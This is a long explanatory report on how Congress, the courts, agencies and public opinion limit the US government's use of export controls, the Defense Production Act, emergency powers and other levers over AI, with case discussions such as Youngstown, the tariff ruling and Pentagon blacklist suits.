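# How separation of powers and public opinion constrain US government use of its influence over AI

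## The government's levers over AI and the branches that hold them

The United States government has many levers over artificial intelligence (AI), meaning tools that affect how people research, develop or use it. The government funds research, buys AI systems, licenses chip exports, screens foreign investors, investigates companies and passes laws. The Constitution divides control of these levers among three branches. Congress passes laws and approves spending, the president and federal agencies carry out the laws, and the courts settle disputes about what the laws and the Constitution allow. Under this separation of powers, an official who wants to use a lever usually needs someone else to consent, or at least not to interfere.

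A check is any power or pressure that constrains an official, such as a court order or a refusal by Congress to fund a programme. State governments, companies and individual officials also hold checks. Public opinion is a looser check. Polls aren't binding, but elected officials know they will have to face voters.

### The levers, who decides, and on what legal basis

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), a University of Oxford review, ranks ten levers in existing US law by how likely the government would be to use them on AI for national security reasons. The ranking is, by the review's own account, subjective, and it is based largely on how well an administration could justify using each lever on security grounds. The review excludes new legislation and wartime powers, and leaves the government's general purchasing power for later research. The table lists the ten levers in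 the review's order, followed by three that it did not rate separately.

| Lever | Who decides | Legal basis | Likelihood of use for AI, as judged in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Funding agencies; White House budget and science offices | Annual spending laws; agencies' founding statutes | In use; further use likely |
| Foreign investment restrictions | An interagency committee under the Treasury; the president | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act; a 2018 reform statute | In use; further use likely |
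| Export controls | The president; the Commerce Department, with State, Defense, Energy and Treasury | Mainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | In use; further use likely |
| Visa vetting | State and Homeland Security departments | Immigration and Nationality Act | In limited use; further use plausible |
| Wider visa pathways | State and Homeland Security departments | Immigration and Nationality Act | Major reform unlikely; smaller changes depend on the administration |
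| Secrecy orders on patents | Patent and Trademark Office; defence agencies; the president | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Possibly in isolated use; extensive use highly unlikely outside a security crisis |
| Voluntary screening of papers before publication | National Science Foundation; Defense Department; National Security Agency | Researchers' consent; a presidential directive for federally funded work | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concern |
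| Defense Production Act | The president; Commerce and Defense departments | The 1950 Act, which Congress must renew periodically | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concern |
| Antitrust enforcement | Justice Department; Federal Trade Commission; private litigants; courts | Sherman, Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Acts | Unlikely for security purposes |
| "Born secret" classification | Energy Department, for nuclear research | Atomic Energy Act of 1946; AI would need a similar law | Very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concern |
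| Procurement | The agency that buys, above all the Defense Department | Spending laws and procurement statutes | Not rated separately |
| Consumer enforcement | Federal Trade Commission | Federal Trade Commission Act | Not rated |
| New statutes | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The Constitution | Not rated |

Congress appears in the second column only in the last row, but its statutes make up most of the third. The president and the agencies use the levers day to day, with powers that Congress has delegated to them. Other inventories divide the levers differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 15, of which nine are direct and six are "enabling" levers that strengthen the rest.

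Research funding gives the government more influence through some agencies than through others. At the National Science Foundation, panels of outside experts assess grant applications, programme managers can rarely depart from the panels' verdicts, and the researcher then runs the project. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for breakthrough technology, programme managers help set a project's technical direction and check its progress against milestones. In procurement, the Defense Department specifies in a contract what a system must do, and the supplier has to deliver it. This gives the government little influence over a market where it is a small customer. Fischer and colleagues put the department's share of chip purchases below 1%, and noted that it had lost most of its influence over the chip industry's priorities.

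A company that wants to export a controlled item applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the export control system, and BIS can set detailed conditions. Its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applicants must certify, among other things, that shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must first test the chips.

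The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of US companies and can recommend that the president block them. In 2017, President Trump blocked a Chinese-backed buyer from acquiring the chip designer Lattice Semiconductor. Since a 2018 reform, the committee can also review minority stakes, such as those that would give the investor a board seat or access to unpublished technical information.

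The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, and finance new production capacity. Over the decades Congress has expanded the Act's definition of "national defense" to include natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties now use it as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. The argument for the broad definition is that dangerous shortages are not always military, and the government relied on the Act in the Covid-19 pandemic. The president decides when to invoke the Act. On June 11, 2026, Trump did so over limited capacity and supply chains, in a memorandum to the defence secretary finding that conditions existed which "may pose a direct threat to the national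 defense" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*).

The Patent Office can order inventors not to disclose what is in their patent applications, and 5,915 of these secrecy orders were in force in 2020. The orders have limited reach over AI because they cover only patent applications, and AI researchers tend to put their results online almost at once. Under the much broader "born secret" doctrine, information relevant to making nuclear weapons counts as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher produced it with private money.

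Antitrust law lets the government sue companies that abuse market power and, in extreme cases, break them up. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues judged it a poor tool for security policy because law and tradition tie it to protecting competition. The Justice Department has since opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia, according to a photo caption in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. An ordinary competition case would not contradict the 2021 judgment, which concerned only uses with a security motive.

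The Defense Production Act tests the ranking more clearly. The 2021 review considered the Act mainly as a way to obtain goods and recruit experts, and found it hard to imagine why anyone would apply it to AI software. In January 2024, however, the Biden administration began using it to obtain information, by making AI developers report safety tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened the AI company Anthropic with it (Grantham-Philips 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). The review's forecast was conditional on security concern staying roughly where it was, and concern rose a great deal.

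### Statutes, orders, rules and rulings

Four kinds of legal act come up again and again in disputes over these levers.

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house enacts over the president's veto. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. For instance, Executive Order 13859 of 2019 directed agencies to review their regulatory authority over AI, according to the Center for American Progress's *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*. An executive order can change how agencies use their powers, but it cannot give them powers that neither the Constitution nor a statute supplies.

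President Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States by executive order in 1975 to monitor foreign investment, but it was Congress that granted the power to block an acquisition on national security grounds, in 1988.

An agency rule, also called a regulation, binds companies and individuals directly, as long as it stays within the agency's delegated authority. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues the final version. Rules cite the authority behind them, and these citations roughly reflect the legal order. One citation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a January 2025 regulation on chips and AI models, lists statutes first, including the 2018 export control law, and then five executive orders, the oldest from 1994.

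Courts can rule only on disputes that someone brings to them, so they cannot review the government's use of a lever unless someone with a right to sue challenges it.

The Constitution outranks all other US law, and statutes outrank executive orders and agency rules. A court can refuse to enforce a statute, order, or rule that conflicts with higher law. Congress can override a court's reading of a statute by rewriting the statute, but only a constitutional amendment or a later court decision can change a court's reading of the Constitution. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one, while changing an agency rule ordinarily requires issuing another rule.

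This last point also applies to a president's own announcements. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The announcement did not itself amend the export regulations. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS carried out the new policy by issuing a rule that took effect on January 15, alongside a tariff on chips entering the country for the required testing.

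### What a check can do to a lever

A check can have five different effects, but people often judge it only by whether it stopped something.

- Block: the government cannot use the lever in the case at hand. A federal judge can do this to an antitrust settlement, since the Justice Department's settlements need a judge's finding that they are in the public interest.
- Delay: the government uses the lever, but later than it wanted to.
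- Narrow: the government uses the lever on fewer people, products or countries, or with weaker terms.
- Redirect: the government gives up one lever, or one version of it, and pursues the same aim by another.
- Deter: officials expect resistance and never try.

When government action is delayed, it is often narrowed too. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on possible export controls over 14 categories of emerging technology. The AI category ranged from computer vision to speech recognition. The department received 245 comments, including ones from Google, Facebook and OpenAI, and many of the researchers and companies who commented were critical. By February 2019 a White House technology official had told an audience that the eventual list would be much shorter. The first new controls appeared only in 2020, and the one on AI covered a single kind of software, for analysing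 geospatial imagery. The comments were not binding, and other things may have slowed the department down, but the timing is consistent with the comments having had an effect.

The AI Diffusion Rule is an example of the government redirecting its export controls. BIS issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration, and it would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, with Trump in office and industry and allied governments protesting, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The government still aimed to keep advanced chips from China, and in November 2026 it turned to a different set of licence requirements. It is hard to say how much of this shift was due to the protests and how much to the change of president.

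Deterrence is the hardest effect to observe because it produces no dispute. Fischer and colleagues judged a "born secret" law for AI very unlikely, partly because many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional and researchers would probably challenge it in court. If officials reasoned the same way, the First Amendment constrained them without a court ruling.

### One export rule, point by point

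The replacement controls of November 2026, for example, require a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equal to roughly 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the rule on November 16 and it took effect on November 19.

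This was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments, so only the first three of the following points came before it was in force.

1. Congress, through the underlying statute. BIS acts under the 2018 Act, and Congress can amend it.
2. The departments that draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The office that signs a rule is evidently not always the one that decides it, and any department with a hand in the drafting can object.
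3. White House review. The Office of Management and Budget contains the government's regulatory review office, as Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* notes, and that office can hold up a rule that counts as significant.
4. Public comment. The 2018 Act let BIS skip this step beforehand, but comments are open until January 19, 2027, and BIS can revise the rule in response.
5. The courts. An exporter can sue, although the 2018 Act also exempts export controls from the APA's provisions on judicial review. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that BIS went beyond the statute.
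6. Congress again, through hearings, conditions on spending or a law overturning the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight.
7. The officials who handle licences. They can grant applications freely, refuse them or let them sit.
8. Chip sellers and data centre operators. The rule depends on them to find out who their customers really are, and data centres already serving the affected companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
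9. Voters, who can install a president or a Congress with other views. A new administration can simply stop enforcing a rule, and the AI Diffusion Rule then sat unenforced for about 18 months before BIS formally rescinded most of it.

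## When the president needs authority from Congress

The November 2026 chip controls rest on a statute, so a company that sues over them has to argue about what the statute allows. Presidents sometimes act under a much vaguer statute or without one. In disputes over those actions, lawyers usually start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 case about steel mills.

### The steel seizure of 1952

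In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers could not agree on new contracts. Federal mediators and a wage board failed to settle the dispute, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman signed an executive order directing his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress took no action.

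The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government's lawyers argued that nearly every weapon needed steel, that even a brief stoppage would endanger the country, and that the president therefore had "inherent power" to act. A district judge rejected this argument and issued an injunction on April 30. An appeals court suspended it the same day, and the Supreme Court took the case on May 3. The Court ruled against Truman on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure. The vote was 6–3, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952)*.

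Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (FindLaw) found that neither the statutes nor the Constitution gave Truman the power he claimed. Two statutes did let the president seize property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. The government called the seizure procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

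Congress had also considered this very power and declined to grant it. In 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act on labour relations, it rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize businesses to prevent strikes in an emergency. It chose mediation, boards of inquiry and, in some cases, temporary injunctions, after which the union was free to strike. Given that history, Truman was overriding a choice Congress had already made, rather than filling a gap it had left. A rejected amendment is not a law, and legislators vote against amendments for all sorts of reasons, but this rejection was consistent with the statute that Congress did pass.

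Black also rejected the argument that Truman had this authority as commander in chief. He wrote that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities." Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two other dissenters thought this understated the emergency. In their view, Truman was maintaining supplies for military programmes Congress had approved until Congress could decide what to do, and earlier presidents had done similar things.

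### Jackson's three categories, applied to AI

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Justice Black sharply separated making law from carrying it out. Justice Jackson agreed with the result but thought a president's power varies with the position Congress has taken. He distinguished three situations, and later courts have relied on his opinion more than on Black's.

- **Congress has authorised the action**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its maximum, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
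- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the president and Congress may both have authority. The result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- **The action conflicts with what Congress wants**, whether Congress said so or implied it. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

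Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had set three procedures for obtaining industrial property and Truman had used none of them. He would give a president the widest latitude in commanding the armed forces against the outside world, but not when the president used that power in a domestic economic dispute.

The November 2026 chip controls are an example of authorised action, because controlling who may buy advanced chips is close to the core of the power Congress granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

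A presidential order barring an American company from releasing a new AI model in the United States would fall in the zone of twilight, because Congress has neither set up a general licensing system for models nor forbidden one. Even if the president cited the danger and Congress's silence, the president's position would be weak, because the Constitution gives the president little independent power over what private companies sell at home. If Congress had recently voted down a licensing system, the order would look much like Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

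The payments that Nvidia and AMD agreed to make on chip sales to China are the most likely case of the president acting against Congress's will, because the 2018 Act bans licence fees.

The Youngstown categories don't settle much by themselves, because government lawyers nearly always claim that some statute authorises what the president did. The court then has to decide how broadly to read that statute. Anthropic also made a Youngstown claim in its 2026 suit against the government, but the claim failed.

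### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that a statute gives the executive branch an extraordinary power. They do this partly because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and partly because they assume legislators are unlikely to hand over an enormous decision in a vague phrase.

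The Supreme Court used the doctrine against the Biden administration. In 2022 it refused to read a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as permission to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people. In 2023 it held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not cover cancelling $430 billion of debt. The wording in both cases could have been stretched to allow the policy, but the Court declined to read it that broadly.

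Trump's tariffs raised the same problem. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives a president who has declared a national emergency over an unusual foreign threat a list of economic powers, including the power to "regulate" imports. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every country, reaching 145% on most Chinese goods. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the government collected more than $200 billion.

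Small businesses and 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. IEEPA's long list of verbs includes "block", "compel" and "prohibit", but the statute never mentions duties. When Congress does delegate tariff power, it says so plainly and usually adds caps, time limits or investigations. No earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA.

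The government's best reply was that a president who can ban imports must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that tariffs differ in kind from the listed powers because tariffs raise revenue.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it, and rejected exceptions for emergency statutes and, in tariff cases, for foreign affairs. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have given the president more room in foreign affairs. So only three justices supported the passage about emergencies, and The Regulatory Review argues that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. But Gorsuch thought that what Kagan called context, including the lack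 of precedent and the size of the power claimed, was the major questions doctrine under another name. The disagreement may not matter much to a president who claims a large new power over AI under an old statute, since either method can defeat the claim.

### Emergency powers over chips, cloud services and models

The tariff ruling leaves most of IEEPA intact. A president can still block or prohibit transactions involving foreign property interests, and the Court declined to say exactly how far the power to "regulate" imports extends.

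A president can therefore probably use emergency powers to ban chip exports, but not to charge for them. IEEPA expressly lets presidents prohibit exports. When Congress let an earlier export control law lapse in 2001, presidents used IEEPA to keep the controls running until 2018. An export charge would face legal obstacles from both the tariff ruling and the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports. Roberts argued that if "regulate" included taxing, IEEPA's power to regulate exports would be partly unconstitutional.

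The president can also use IEEPA to regulate cloud services when the customer is foreign. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some who trained large AI models. Such a rule looks fairly likely to survive a court challenge after the tariff case, since it concerns dealings with foreigners and raises no revenue. An emergency order about American customers of an American data centre would be much harder to defend.

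The law is least certain for models. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, could argue that they qualify for the exemption too. The government could answer that weights are a working product, closer to software than to a book, and that the exemption leaves out some material already under export control.

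A president might also try to reach a purely domestic model through the developer's foreign investors, because IEEPA covers property in which a foreign national has "any interest". The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* warns about this sort of reasoning. Technology policy almost always has an international side, so if foreign affairs excused the president from needing clear authority, emergency powers could cover much of the domestic economy. But foreign threats can develop faster than Congress can act, which is why Congress wrote IEEPA in broad terms. Kavanaugh's point about flexibility is stronger for a ban on selling computing power to a foreign military than it was for a worldwide tariff.

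### What the Defense Production Act allows

Truman could have used the Defense Production Act in 1952 but acted without it. In 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed three of the Act's seven titles and let the other four expire, including the one that gave the power to requisition property.

| Part of the Act | What the president can do | Bearing on AI |
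|---|---|---|
| Title I | Make companies accept government orders and put them first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Priority access to chips, computing power or existing AI services |
| Title III | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production | Chip supply, critical minerals and electricity for data centres |
| Title VII | Gather information, make voluntary agreements with industry and recruit executives | The 2023 reporting requirement for large models |
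| Titles II, IV, V and VI (expired in 1953) | Requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes, control consumer and property credit | None now in force |

Under Title I the president must consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A further test in the Act requires the material to be scarce, critical and impossible to obtain otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this test as a condition on Title I generally, but the statute attaches it to controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The difference could matter for AI because computing power is scarce, while a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost.

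Presidents can interpret "national defense" broadly under Title III of the Defense Production Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. The money came from a $1 billion fund that Congress approved in 2025 without written instructions about energy. Trump had formally determined that natural gas capacity was critical to defence operations. A similar finding for data centres would not be a large step, and Congress could anticipate it.

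The Biden administration used the Act to demand safety-test reports through an October 2023 executive order on AI. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above the models then on the market. Developers also had to describe their training plans and the security of the model's weights, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. The order relied on the Title VII power to collect information about industry. Critics said Congress meant that power for surveys of industrial capacity, and that Biden was using it to start regulating AI. The administration argued that the government cannot judge the country's defence capacity without knowing what the most powerful models can do.

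No court settled the question before Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and ended the reporting requirement by revoking Biden's order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it.

### Could the Act force a company to alter a model?

The Pentagon's February 2026 threat against Anthropic raised a harder question than reporting did, namely what an order under Title I could demand. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, available for every lawful purpose, but the company would not let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. An order could have demanded priority access to the service as Anthropic already sold it, the same service without the contractual limits, or a retrained model that would do things the existing one refused to do.

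One argument for a broad power is that Title I of the Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods, and lets the president allocate them "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Military suppliers also routinely adapt their products to the customer. In March 2020 Trump used Title I to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had not previously sold, although the company was already preparing to make them. Supporters can also argue that an elected government, answerable to Congress and the courts, should decide how the military uses a tool, and that a private supplier should not be able to veto that decision.

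The argument against using Title I of the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic retrain Claude is that Title I concerns which orders a supplier fills first. The Commerce Department's own regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A retrained Claude would arguably be a new item, and the limits on use were arguably part of Anthropic's terms. The department could rewrite those regulations, but a court would still ask whether Congress had clearly granted a power to redesign a product against its maker's wishes. Congress also let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and commandeering a company's engineers to rebuild its product looks more like requisitioning than like prioritizing an order.

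An order for priority access to the existing service would probably survive a legal challenge, but an order to retrain the model probably wouldn't. The outcome is harder to predict for an order to supply the existing model without its limits. The Pentagon never tested any of these options and instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### The Act's expiry date

Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026. Congress extended it from September 30 in a stopgap spending law, whose text is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the president signed it on September 2. Congress routinely extends the Act, but it lapsed in October and November 2025, and for ten months in 1990 and 1991. A few sections never expire, as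 the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes, and one of them is the basis for reviewing foreign investment.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. This gives Congress an advantage it lacks under IEEPA, where it needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency over the president's objection.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service observes that this could restrict a power the president now uses at his own discretion. The restriction may be weaker than it appears, because the president himself declares national emergencies, and dozens declared under IEEPA are still in force. The bill would also loosen Title III, which now requires an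 act of Congress for purchases and subsidies for projects above a certain size, by requiring only a notice to the committees in charge.

### A share of chip sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in exchange for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive had bargained him down. Later that month Nvidia told investors the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payments.

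Two legal bans stand in the way of the government taking a percentage of chip export revenue. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court has enforced this strictly. In 1998 it unanimously struck down a harbour charge as applied to exports, because exporters paid a percentage of their cargo's value rather than a price for the services they used. A percentage of chip revenue has the same defect. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

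The administration presented the payments as a deal in which companies with no right to a licence freely accepted the terms, and the public received something in return for access to a valuable market. On this view, the payments were not a tax, because the companies agreed to them, or a fee for considering an application, because they were a share of later sales. The government can also argue that chips sent straight from Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made, to China have not been "exported from any State".

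The geographical argument is serious for chips that never enter the United States. The argument from consent is weaker. A company can often waive its own rights, but the export clause limits what the government may do, and it would have little effect if officials could withhold a licence until the exporter agreed to pay. The ban on fees would also have little effect if agencies could collect the money afterwards.

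By January 2026 the government had a different method, a 25% import tariff that came with the new rule on exports to China. Chips bound for American data centres were exempt, so much of the tariff fell on chips that were imported only for the required tests. The government imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. Section 232 is a much stronger legal basis than IEEPA because it explicitly refers to duties, a distinction the U.S. Supreme Court drew in the tariff case. Critics can still say that a tax on goods that enter the country only in order to leave it is an export tax in substance. The legal bans seem to have changed the form of the charge more than they protected anyone from paying it.

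It is hard to find anyone who could bring the question to court. A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury of its own that a court can remedy. Nvidia and AMD would have standing once they paid, but they want the licences, and the office they would sue also decides their next applications. Taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government raises money, and individual members of Congress usually cannot sue because a president ignored a statute. Shareholders would have to persuade a court that the loss was theirs and not the company's. Chinese buyers may bear some of the cost through higher prices, but the Constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection.

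The importers who defeated the IEEPA tariffs were charged without having asked the government for anything. A company that has made a deal with the government has much less reason to challenge what it pays. It could still sue for a refund later, as exporters did over the harbour charge, perhaps under another administration or after it has stopped selling to China. Until then, it is mainly up to Congress to object, and members have proposed bills on chip exports.

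## How courts review agency decisions, and what limits the courts

A company with standing that is willing to sue usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A *Youngstown* case is about whether the president had the power to act at all, but under the APA a judge can also find that officials misread a statute, skipped a required step or drew a conclusion their evidence doesn't support. The APA doesn't cover the president personally, so plaintiffs challenging a presidential order normally sue the department that carries it out.

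Several technology companies have made these arguments about a Pentagon blacklist. Congress requires the defence secretary to name the "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Pentagon's first such list, published in June 2020 under an older statute, had 20 companies. By June 2026 the list had grown to 188, according to Quartz (2026), including the new additions Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models. The Pentagon may not contract with a listed company, and from 2027 it may not buy the company's products through third parties either.

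### An APA challenge, step by step

A judge first checks that the agency's decision is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. A proposed rule doesn't qualify, and the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic probably wouldn't have either. But an informal announcement can qualify. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed an order the defence secretary had issued in a social media post.

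The plaintiff also needs standing, which means showing that the agency's decision injured it in particular. A blacklisted company can easily show this, but someone who thinks the government is too lenient usually can't, because everyone else shares the danger they fear. Courts also presume that they can't review an agency's choice not to enforce a rule. When BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced for 18 months, the rule's supporters had little prospect of getting a court to order enforcement. Court review therefore does much more to stop the government from using its influence over AI than to make the government use it.

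The judge then works from the record, the documents officials had before them when they decided. Neither government lawyers nor the judge can add better reasons later. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this rule in August 2026 to a case brought by the Chinese drone maker DJI. The Pentagon had blacked out every word under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base," and a trial judge had upheld that finding by drawing on other parts of the file. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, called this a straightforward violation of the rule, because nobody could tell whether the Pentagon had relied on that evidence. The trial judge may now examine the classified explanation and decide whether it supports the finding.

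The agency also needs authority under the statute and a reasoned explanation for its decision. A judge will set aside a decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts their own evidence. The evidence need only be enough that a reasonable person could accept it as adequate. DJI lost on this point. The Pentagon had a news article reporting that China recognised DJI as one of 1,636 national technology centres and that such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. The article didn't show that DJI had received any of these benefits through its recognition, but the judges thought it reasonable to infer that it had.

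WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research for drug makers, won under the same test. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that all three of the Pentagon's reasons rested on misreadings. Officials had concluded that a Chinese state-owned fund held 5.32% of WuXi, but the fund had put 5.32% of its own assets into WuXi shares, a stake the company calculated at about 0.001%. Officials had also relied on a table to find that WuXi ran studies with universities and a hospital linked to the Chinese military, but the table named WuXi only as an outside laboratory. By the Pentagon's reasoning, the University of Michigan would also have been a Chinese military company, because the same table listed it in a more central role.

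If the plaintiff wins, the court usually cancels the agency's decision, a remedy called vacatur. The court can also send the decision back without cancelling it, so that it stays in force while officials correct the mistake. Either way, the agency can often reach the same result again with a better explanation.

Because a full case is slow, plaintiffs often ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts while the case continues. They have to show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer harm a later judgment can't repair, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. Lost sales can count as irreparable harm in suits against the government, because it is generally immune from paying damages.

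### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge preferred another. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. They can give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently for a long time, but they don't have to follow it.

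*Loper Bright* matters for AI because Congress has passed few laws about AI, so agencies apply old ones. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from AI developers in September 2024, judges no longer had to accept its reading of the Defense Production Act just because that reading was reasonable. Unlike the major questions doctrine, which covers only extraordinary claims of power, *Loper Bright* also applies to modest claims and to agencies that read a statute narrowly to avoid regulating.

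At oral argument, Justice Kagan used AI as an example of why Congress might want agencies to fill gaps in statutes. She said legislators can't foresee how the technology will develop, and judges know little about it. Chief Justice Roberts answered in the majority opinion that interpreting statutes is the job of judges, and that under *Chevron* the meaning of a law could change with each administration.

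Judges still defer to agencies on facts, as DJI found, and Congress can explicitly grant agencies discretion. For example, the statute behind the Pentagon list lets the defence secretary treat any related security or intelligence body he "deems appropriate" as part of the Chinese military. A judge would then mainly ask whether he had stayed within that grant. If Congress wants an agency to keep up with AI, it can include similar language in an AI statute.

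### Where review is thin

Export controls are the most important gap in judicial review for AI. Under *50 U.S.C. § 4821*, the 2018 Act's exemption from the APA covers rulemaking and hearings as well as judicial review. The two exceptions concern penalties, so a company gets a formal hearing if BIS wants to fine it, but not if BIS refuses it a licence. Congress had already shielded the Commerce Department's decisions from APA review in the 1979 export control law, according to National Academies Press.

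An exporter can't use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to argue that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no good reason to cap shipments of a chip to China at half of the chip's American sales. It can still claim that BIS exceeded its authority under the statute, but the Supreme Court indicated in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed when made outside the APA. A plaintiff generally has to show that the agency did something a statute specifically forbids. Because a statute specifically bans export licence fees, the government's 15% share of chip revenue was more open to challenge than most export decisions, though nobody sued.

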